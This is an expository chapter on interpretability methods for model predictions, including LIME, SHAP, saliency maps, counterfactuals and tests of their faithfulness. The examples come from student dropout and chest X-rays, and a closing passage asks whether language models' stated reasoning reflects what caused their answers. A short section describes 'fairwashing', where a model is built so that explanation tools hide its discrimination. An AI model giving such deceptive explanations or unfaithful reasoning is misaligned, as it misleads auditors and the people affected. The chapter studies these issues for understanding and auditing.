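The student's risk is 0.70, and the baseline risk, with neither problem, is 0.10. An explanation has to account for the 0.60 difference. With two inputs, the table already does this in full. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". With dozens of inputs, the table would be too long to read, so people need a summary.

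### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It works on any model that its user can run on new inputs:

1. Describe the case as a list of parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of an essay, the patches of an image or the entries in a student's record.
2. Make many altered copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
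3. Run the model on every copy and note the output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²). The width σ controls how fast the weight shrinks.
5. Fit a small linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a chosen number of parts.

LIME fits the linear model by minimising the sum, over all copies, of the copy's weight × (model's output − linear model's output)². This produces a short list of parts with positive or negative weights. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

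The width σ is an obscure setting, but it can change the fitted weights substantially. In the dropout example, let D² be the number of problems switched off. If σ is very large, all four rows of the table count equally, and the fitted weights are 0.35 for missed assignments and 0.25 for low quiz scores. If σ is small enough that each switched-off problem cuts a row's weight to a ninth, the fitted weights are 0.47 and 0.37, because the fit depends mostly on the rows closest to this student, where each problem makes the other worse. These weights add up to 0.84, well over the 0.60 they are supposed to explain. The fitted line describes the model only near this student, and it would give a student with neither problem a risk of −0.14. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's users choose such settings by rule of thumb.

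Someone also has to decide what "switched off" means. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues turned patches grey. For a record, the usual substitute is a typical value, which someone has to choose. The copies are also random, so two runs can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the parts it is given. If those parts are image patches, they can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image. And if the model's output curves sharply even near the case being explained, no straight line will fit it well, though the user can at least measure and report how well the line fits.

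LIME can still reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The classifier's most important words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

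### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and a baseline. The method starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

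With two features there are only two orders:

| Order | Missed assignments add | Low quiz scores add |
|---|---|---|
| Missed assignments first | 0.20 (0.10 to 0.30) | 0.40 (0.30 to 0.70) |
| Low quiz scores first | 0.50 (0.20 to 0.70) | 0.10 (0.10 to 0.20) |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The attributions are 0.35 and 0.25, which sum to the full rise of 0.60. For n features, the formula for feature i is

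φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A clinician would see the result as a list of additions and subtractions. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average patient's risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and current medication subtracts 1.

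Lundberg and Lee showed that, once v is fixed, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These are good reasons to prefer SHAP to an arbitrary way of dividing the output among features, but they don't guarantee that a teacher or doctor can answer their question from the attributions.

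Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every combination of features, which is impractical when there are many features. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's methods, estimates them from a sample of combinations. It uses LIME's regression, with weights chosen so that including every combination would give the exact Shapley values. For models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP calculates exact values quickly.

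### Two models with the same attributions

A second dropout model predicts a risk of 0.10 with neither problem, 0.45 with missed assignments only, 0.35 with low quiz scores only and 0.70 with both. Missed assignments add 0.35 to the risk and low quiz scores add 0.25, whichever is added first. The attributions are therefore 0.35 and 0.25, the same as for the first model.

An adviser might want to know how far the predicted risk would fall if the student caught up on the assignments. It would fall from 0.70 to 0.20 in the first model, but only to 0.35 in the second. The adviser can't tell from the attributions which to expect.

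The two models differ in whether missed assignments and low quiz scores interact. In the first, missed assignments alone add 0.20 to the prediction, low quiz scores alone add 0.10, and having both adds a further 0.30. SHAP splits that 0.30 equally between the two features, so it attributes 0.35 to missed assignments. But catching up on the assignments lowers the prediction by 0.50, because it removes the entire 0.30 as well as the 0.20. The second model has no interaction, so the attribution equals the drop.

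An attribution can be zero for a feature that matters. The two-input network from earlier outputs 1 only when exactly one input is present. With both present, and a baseline of neither, each input adds 1 in one order and subtracts 1 in the other. These average to zero, so both attributions are zero, yet removing either input changes the output from 0 to 1.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on what attributions can show about how a model responds when a feature changes. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and which treat features separately when the features don't interact. Among models as flexible as neural networks, there are always pairs that share an attribution but respond quite differently when a feature changes.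 In the worst case, someone who sees only the attribution can do no better than guess whether raising a feature would raise the output. Attributions may still be informative for a particular model, and the theorem doesn't apply to linear models. But people do misread attributions as measures of a feature's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trial analysis that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

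They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model and then querying it directly. The adviser would run the model again with the assignments marked as complete.

Even this shows the adviser only how the model's prediction changes when the record is edited. Suppose the student missed the assignments because of a night job. If the college excused the missing work, the predicted risk would fall by 0.50, but the student would still have the job. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that a feature with a high SHAP value may be a stand-in for an unmeasured cause. The college would have to try helping students catch up, preferably with a comparison group, to find out whether it keeps them enrolled.

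### The choice of baseline

The 0.35 and 0.25 also depend on comparing the student with someone who has neither problem. If we instead compare the same student with one who misses assignments but does well on quizzes, the baseline risk is 0.30, and the full rise of 0.40 is attributed to the quiz scores. Missed assignments get zero because both students miss them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a similar example with the model x₁ × x₂, where changing only the baseline changes the attributions from (½, ½) to (0, 1). They regard both answers as correct because each describes a different comparison.

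A baseline of all zeros is common but often makes no sense. A blood pressure of zero doesn't mean that the blood pressure is unknown. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that perhaps no single baseline can represent missing information, which is one reason to average over a background group instead. If one hospital compares a patient with all its inpatients and another compares the same patient only with others in intensive care, they will get different attributions from the same model. A chart of attributions should therefore name the background group, which is otherwise hidden from the reader.

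### Features that go together

Averaging over a group causes another problem when features are correlated. A hypothetical third dropout model uses only missed assignments and ignores how often students log in to the course site. It predicts a risk of 0.70 for students who miss assignments and 0.10 for everyone else. Half of all students miss assignments. Of those students, 90% rarely log in, compared with 10% of the others. The average predicted risk is 0.40, so for a student who misses assignments and rarely logs in, SHAP divides the 0.30 difference between the features.

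The interventional, or marginal, approach replaces an unknown feature with values from randomly chosen students, regardless of what else is known about this student. It attributes the whole 0.30 to missed assignments and nothing to logins. The conditional approach uses only students who match this student on the known features. Knowing that someone rarely logs in then raises the expected risk from 0.40 to 0.64, because 90% of such students also miss assignments. The attributions become 0.18 for missed assignments and 0.12 for logins, even though the model never uses logins.

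*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example of this kind to argue that conditional values can mislead. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem with real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features, but the conditional approach also gave credit to the other seven. They also showed that if a patient's value for every feature is unique in the data, all the features get equal credit, however the model uses them. In their view, having so many versions of the Shapley value makes the proof of uniqueness meaningless. That is a little strong, because the proof does hold once someone has chosen a version, although it can't show which version to choose.

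The interventional approach can produce implausible cases, such as a student who hands in every assignment without ever logging in. As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows, the model may have had little or no training data for such cases, so it has to extrapolate. Conditional values avoid this problem, but they require an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this dependence is typically unknown.

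An auditor may even want an explanation to credit a feature the model doesn't use. If a model ignores race but relies on postcode, a conditional attribution to race warns the auditor that postcode is acting as a proxy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this argument and concludes that both conditional and interventional approaches have serious problems. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, with interventional values for applicants who want to know why a model made a prediction and conditional values for scientists looking for relationships in biological data. On that reasoning, a student or patient contesting an output should get interventional values.

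Explanations depend on the method and its settings to varying degrees. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, predicted students' answers from 13 features of their work in a tutoring system. Although many of the features were correlated, some strongly, TreeSHAP ranked them in almost the same order with a conditional and an interventional setting, but the sizes of individual attributions could differ. In contrast, Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, found that five different explanation methods disagreed systematically about the same students and models.

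### Saliency maps of a patient's scan

A scan has too many pixels to switch off one by one, so gradient methods use calculus instead. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Suppose a network gives a patient's chest X-ray a high score S for pneumonia. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculate the gradient of S for every pixel and display its size:

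M(i, j) = |∂S / ∂I(i, j)|

Here I(i, j) is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients at once, so the map is quick to make. A bright spot marks a pixel where a small change in brightness would change the score a lot. Because the formula drops the gradient's sign, a radiologist can't tell from the map whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score.

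A region can be important even if its gradient is small. Suppose part of the network adds up the evidence for pneumonia but caps the total at 1, and this scan has a total of 3. Reducing the total to 2.9 leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is zero. But erasing all the evidence would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, a later method, deals with this by starting from a baseline image and changing it gradually into the scan. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change in brightness. These attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the scan and the baseline. Like SHAP, the method needs a baseline, and programmers often use a black image. Any pixel that is black in the scan then gets an attribution of zero, because it hasn't changed. That is awkward for chest X-rays, where air looks dark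 and a collapsed lung shows up partly as a dark space.

Maps of single pixels are noisy. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), makes a coarser and usually more readable map. It works on convolutional networks, in which each layer produces a stack of grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight for that pattern, multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

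αₖ = average over all positions of ∂S / ∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

For example, suppose two patterns have weights of 0.5 and −1. Where their strengths are 4 and 1, the total is 2 − 1 = 1, and the map lights up. Where they are 1 and 3, the total is 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and the map is blank. A doctor looking at the blank area can't tell whether the network found nothing there or found evidence against pneumonia.

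The grids are small, 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, one cell covers a block of 256 pixels. The coloured heatmap looks smooth because the display software blends these blocks together. The user chooses which layer to use. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the last convolutional layer as the typical choice because its patterns carry more information about the class, even though its grid is coarser.

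Grad-CAM separates one class from another better than some pixel methods do. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the older gradient-based maps for "cat" and "dog" looked nearly identical, while Grad-CAM highlighted the right animal for each. That matters for a scan that might show two diseases. But both kinds of map show only which part of the image influenced the prediction, so a highlighted area over the base of the left lung might reflect fluid, a rib, a tube or the way the machine exposed the image. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tested what their maps suggested by swapping the laterality markers.

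### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input, ideally the smallest one, that would have changed the output. Suppose the college flags every student whose predicted risk is above 0.25. Under the first dropout model, the explanation for the flagged student would be "without the missed assignments, you would not have been flagged", because the risk would be 0.20. Under the second model, removing either problem alone leaves the risk above 0.25, so the student would have to fix both. The counterfactuals differ even though the two models had identical SHAP attributions.

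Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find the changed input x′ by keeping the model f fixed and minimising

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. To find one, a search looks for a new input that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the model's output is from the target, and the second measures how far the new input is from the original. The search increases the weight on the first term until the output is close enough to the target. The explanation can be as short as one sentence, and the model's owner doesn't have to reveal how the model works.

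The distance d determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With a plain squared distance, the method cut the grade average to 1.5 and the exam score to 38.4. For another student, it suggested a grade average of −1.6. Grades vary over a much narrower range than exam scores, so even a large change in grades added little to the distance. The researchers then divided each change by how much that feature typically varies and added up the absolute sizes, which favours changing few features. With this distance, the first student's grade average stayed at 3.1 and only the exam score changed,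 to 34.

The designer also has to restrict features to possible values and decide which ones may change. The search may find several answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that showing a varied set is often more useful than showing only the closest. They also treat features as if each could change independently. In a diabetes model, they found that one woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3, which is true of the model but isn't medical advice. They accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need a causal model, but argue that people can still use simple counterfactuals to check their data and challenge a decision.

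Some counterfactuals are useful because nobody could act on them. For the Black students in the law school example, every counterfactual in the final version included changing their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students came from the same network but left race unchanged, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race can't show that a model doesn't use it.

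## Do these explanations describe what the model does?

It is hard to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because nobody has a readable record of how a deep network reaches its output to compare the explanation with. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They compare explanation methods with one another, scramble the model to see whether its explanations change, compare heat maps with radiologists' markings, or remove the features that an explanation ranks highest. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another.

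### Five explanations of the same students

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network for each of five online courses from EPFL, a Swiss university, to predict which students would pass. The inputs were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as time spent on videos. The researchers then explained the predictions for 100 students per course with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two methods related to counterfactuals, DiCE and CEM. DiCE looks for the smallest changes that would reverse a prediction, while CEM looks for features that must stay absent for the prediction to hold.

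They converted every explanation into importance scores between 0 and 1 and compared the scores in two main ways. One was Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the features. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and for n features without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. If two methods rank four features the same except that the top two are swapped, the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

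The Jensen–Shannon distance depends on the sizes of the scores. It treats each method's scores as shares of a total and measures how far both sets of shares lie from their average. If one method splits the importance of two features 90 to 10 and another splits it 60 to 40, their rank correlation is 1, but the distance between them is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

On both measures, the two SHAP versions gave similar results, as expected, while LIME's results were far from those of every other method. In the course the researchers examined most closely, LIME assigned all the importance to the second half, while CEM also identified behaviour in the first week as important. A teacher deciding when to step in would therefore look at different weeks depending on the explanation method. When the researchers plotted the scores for all five courses together, the points clustered by explanation method.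 Changing the method made more difference than changing the course, even though each course had its own students and its own network.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a counterfactual and a Shapley value answer different questions. The methods also overlapped in the features they ranked highest, since their five lists of the top five contained only 13 distinct features. But a dashboard could show any of these lists as the reasons a student is at risk, and a teacher couldn't tell which question the list answers.

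Swamy and colleagues also compared the explanations with one instructor's map of which weeks of a course built on which. Week 5 built on week 4, for example, so a model predicting performance in week 5 might be expected to draw on week 4. LIME, SHAP and CEM all partly reflected these dependencies. For week 9, which built on weeks 5 and 6, LIME did not show the link and the other two showed only traces of it. The researchers acknowledge that this is weak evidence about faithfulness either way, because the network may not have used the earlier weeks at all.

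Explanation methods also disagree outside education. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom often saw explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers also compared six methods on criminal-risk records, credit records, news articles and photographs. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when both worked with large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

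Agreement looked better on the criminal-risk records, but those have only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose between them, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or did not know.

Some researchers have responded by training models so that different explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) lets developers adjust the amount of disagreement during training. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* explores adversarial training for the same purpose, but mostly argues for moving to interpretable models. However, agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods with the same flaw will agree.

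Explanation methods still disagree in newer work. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly three methods concentrated their attributions on the chest. Grad-CAM and SHAP gave similar results for a convolutional network while LIME differed, but for a vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed and Grad-CAM differed. So a hospital can't assume that two methods that agree on one model will agree on another.

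### Scrambling the model

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should change a lot when random values replace the weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by randomizing the weights one layer after another, from the output backwards, and redrawing the maps each time.

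Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when the whole network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from both guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model.

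In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as it might for a network that had learned what digits look like. Likewise, if a medical model's saliency map looks the same after the model is trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map isn't explaining the diagnosis.

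The integrated gradients map for a photograph of a bird still looked like a bird after several of the model's layers had become random. The signs of the attributions had changed completely, but this isn't visible in a display that shows only their sizes. Looking at the maps was therefore a poor way to judge them.

Later work corrected part of this. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the network has learned. When the paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that scrambling the weights changed the maps from every method it tested that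 leaves the gradients unmodified.

Tests on medical images gave equally mixed results. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight methods on two data sets. Five failed the scrambling test on one data set, and two failed it on the other. All eight failed at least one of the paper's criteria, which also included whether a method gives repeatable maps.

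The scrambling test can show that a method is unsuitable for a particular task. Passing it is only weak evidence that a method is accurate, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still misrepresent what they do. In the 2026 chest X-ray study, Grad-CAM passed easily. Randomising only the final layer left almost no correlation between the new maps and the originals (0.03 for the convolutional network). The same maps did badly on the tests described below.

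### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) describes CheXlocalize, the usual benchmark for chest X-rays. Two board-certified radiologists outlined each finding on X-rays from Stanford Hospital, and three others marked the same images separately to show how well people do. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the first pair's outline.

Chapagai and colleagues report that, on 520 of these findings, the radiologists had a hit rate of 88.8%, compared with 57.5% for Grad-CAM on the convolutional network and 38.1% for Grad-CAM on the transformer. The convolutional network's hit rate varied widely. Its maps hit enlarged hearts 96% of the time on X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, but hit thickening of the lung's lining 5% of the time on X-rays from Hanoi.

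The heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so a heat map could highlight it without reflecting the evidence the model used. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) controls for this by comparing each predicted box with boxes of the same size in other positions. The radiologists' boxes outperformed the displaced copies, but the boxes derived from models did not. Some of the apparent success of heat maps may therefore come from the size of the highlighted area and the usual position of organs.

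Three-dimensional scans are harder still. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from an older type of network. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none marked the core of the lesion. The paper's own model produced better maps, so these poor results reflect the combination of Grad-CAM and the older network.

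Some evidence favours Grad-CAM. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM's maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as another radiologist's gaze did.

None of these comparisons measures faithfulness directly. Suppose a network recognises collapsed lungs by the chest drain. A faithful map would highlight the drain and count as a miss, while an unfaithful one might highlight the collapsed part of the lung and count as a hit. A low hit rate could therefore mean either that the map misdescribes the model or that the model relies on the wrong evidence. In both cases, a doctor shouldn't treat the highlighted area as the location of the disease. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* recommends using a model trained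 to locate abnormalities when a hospital wants their location, and such models outperformed all eight saliency methods.

### Where the model looked and what it saw

Even when a Grad-CAM map marks the right region, it doesn't show what the network detected there, because the method adds the weighted patterns together at each position. For example, a pattern that responds to fluid might have strength 4 and weight 0.5, which contributes 2. On another patient's scan, a pattern that responds to tubing might have strength 1 and weight 2 at the same position, which also contributes 2, so the two scans get the same colour there.

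This matters most when the model is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues trained both networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions in these tests, and between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. The researchers then tested whether the maps could separate the false alarms from the correct flags.

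Each map's score was the share of its attribution that fell on the chest, divided by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A score of 1 means that the map is no more concentrated on the chest than a uniform one. For the convolutional network, the typical score was about 1.6 for both correct flags and false alarms. When used to tell the two apart, the score had an AUC of 0.48 on the NIH images, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better on all three, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69.

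In Hanoi, 56.6% of this network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced that to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by the maps left a slightly higher share of wrong flags than keeping every flag. Adding the map measure to an error detector calibrated at NIH made the detector worse in Hanoi, because the relation between plausible maps and correct flags reversed between the two sites.

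For the convolutional network, part of the reason is mathematical. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, its map's values add up to the network's score for the disease, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The map therefore shows how the score is spread over the image but doesn't independently check it. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, usually in the chest, as it does for a correct flag.

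Some of the "false alarms" in the NIH data may have been real findings, because the labels came from automated reading of radiology reports. The study also tested only one way of summarising a map, and no radiologists took part, so a person might notice something that the measure misses. Still, the result held for both networks and all three explanation methods, which is a good reason not to take a sensible-looking heat map as reassurance about a particular patient.

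### What the impossibility theorem proves

The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns pairs of models that, like the two dropout models, receive the same attribution but respond differently to a change. We can see why such pairs exist by considering just one feature.

Suppose two models predict a patient's risk from blood lactate alone. The patient's lactate is 3, and the baseline for the explanation is 1.

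| Lactate | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 3 (patient) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

SHAP and integrated gradients produce attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. Lactate is the only feature here, so its attribution is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 in both models. Yet raising this patient's lactate would raise the predicted risk in model A and lower it in model B. The example extends to models with many features, because both methods treat features separately if they don't interact.

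The proof also assumes that the baseline includes values some distance from the case in question, and that the models under consideration are flexible enough for their output to rise and fall in between. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. A rule for deducing the model's behaviour from an attribution might be that a positive attribution means raising the feature raises the output. Under these assumptions, the sensitivity and specificity of any such rule add up to no more than 1 in the worst case, which is what guessing achieves.

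Networks trained for real use might be easier to explain than the theorem's worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of small images. They asked whether attributions could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. These experiments are better evidence about practice than the theorem, but they used no scans or student records, and a doctor would not ask about a single pixel.

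There are ways around the theorem other than using a linear model. A plain gradient reliably answers questions about very small changes to the input. Other questions can be answered by running the model many times on altered inputs. In the paper's example, an auditor wants to know whether ten pixels of a possible watermark affect an X-ray model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot of runs for one patient but practical for an audit.

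*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead.

### Misleading explanations by design

Someone can also deliberately build a model for which LIME and SHAP give misleading explanations, as Slack and co-workers showed in work that Padi and colleagues cite. A model that discriminates could then come with explanations that mention only harmless features. Researchers call this fairwashing. An auditor who suspects bias should directly compare the model's outputs for similar people rather than rely on explanations from the company that built the model.

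### Rankings that passed a removal test

The best recent evidence for faithful explanations in education comes from Padi and colleagues, who ranked the features that predict students' answers. The rankings hardly depended on the TreeSHAP setting. They also hardly changed when the model was retrained on different random selections of students, with average rank correlations of at least 0.99. The larger data set, from the ASSISTments tutoring system, had about 2.6 million answers from 18,022 students.

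A stable ranking can still be wrong, so the researchers also removed the top-ranked features, retrained the model and measured its AUC on students it had not seen. Retraining matters because setting a feature to zero without it gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could harm the predictions even if the feature were unimportant. With all 13 features, the AUC was 0.777.

| Features removed | AUC without TreeSHAP's top features | AUC without permutation's top features | AUC without random features |
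|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

At every step, removing TreeSHAP's top features worsened the predictions more than removing random ones, and the same was true in a smaller data set. But permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the predictions get, did about as well. The test therefore supports sensible feature rankings in general and isn't specific evidence for Shapley values.

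This is good evidence about which features matter overall, but it has limits. The model was a set of boosted decision trees with named inputs, so the result doesn't carry over to deep knowledge tracing or to models that read scans. Retraining without a feature also produces a different model, which may rely on a correlated feature instead. The researchers tested only rankings for all students together, while a teacher would usually see an explanation for one student. The researchers name the stability and faithfulness of explanations for individual students as the most important work still to do.

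### Finding faults across many cases

Rough explanations can be enough to find faults. The same removal test exposed an error in an early version of Padi and colleagues' software, which had calculated a skill's difficulty in a way that revealed the answer. TreeSHAP attributed about 36% of total importance to that feature, and the AUC on new students fell from about 0.77 to 0.63.

The researchers found a second fault in the smaller data set, which listed some questions several times, once for each skill involved. A student's answer could therefore appear in the record of that student's earlier answers. Recent accuracy ranked first of the 13 features before the researchers removed the duplicates and fifth afterwards. The original ranking may well have described the model accurately, since the model could use the leaked answers, but it was misleading about students. The researchers withdrew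 a conclusion about spaced practice that they had based on it.

Saliency maps helped in a similar way in the COVID-19 study, where they drew attention to the letter in the corner of the X-rays. Maps that are wrong about some patients can still reveal a pattern that recurs across hundreds, and a false lead leads only to an extra experiment. But when a doctor relies on a map to treat one patient, a misleading map can harm that patient.

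Averages over many maps can also show that something has changed. When Chapagai and colleagues moved their convolutional network to Stanford, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they could compare, while the transformer's maps became more concentrated overall. A hospital could treat such a shift as a reason to check a sample of cases, but it would need that check to find out whether the model had become less accurate.

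## Can a language model's own reasoning, or its internal activity, serve as an explanation?

A language model can explain its answer in the same prose as the answer itself, whereas SHAP values and heat maps need a separate method. Patients already ask ChatGPT and similar systems for medical advice, and a teacher can ask one to grade an essay and justify the grade. The model's reasons can be worth reading, since a doctor can check whether the cited facts are true and support the diagnosis. But reasons can pass that check even if they didn't produce the answer. Researchers have tested how often this happens, mostly on medical exam questions. Others look instead for meaningful parts in the network's internal activity.

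### Why a stated reason need not be the cause

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from everything before it. If the model writes its answer before its reasons, the reasons can't have caused the answer. Many models now write their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their answer. The model then computes its answer from both the question and the reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer but doesn't have to. Internal activity that never appears as text may already have determined the answer, and the reasoning may simply lead up to it.

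Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They delete a fact that the model cited, plant a misleading hint, or edit the reasoning partway through, then see how the answer or explanation changes. Deleting a cited fact should change the answer if the fact mattered, and a faithful explanation should mention any hint that changed the answer.

### Deleting the facts a model cites

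*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) describes a case given to GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single overriding vessel leaving the heart. Her mother was exposed to lithium and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The researchers asked the model which finding was most likely. It chose low parathyroid hormone and gave as its reason DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can affect the face, heart and parathyroid glands. The researchers then deleted the cited facts one at a time and asked again.

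| Deleted from the case | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Low parathyroid hormone |
| Small jaw and cleft palate | Low parathyroid hormone |
| Heart defect | "Double bubble" sign, which suggests a blocked bowel |
| Mother's substance use | Low parathyroid hormone |

Of the three facts, only the heart defect was necessary for the answer, but the explanation listed them all alike. The model also cited DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid, which Bolla and colleagues count as necessary. Neither appears in the case as printed, so it is hard to know what deleting them changed.

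A network may use a fact that it doesn't need to reach its answer. If the heart defect alone is enough to suggest DiGeorge syndrome, deleting the cleft palate will leave the answer unchanged even if the network used both. An explanation that cites both findings could therefore still be accurate.

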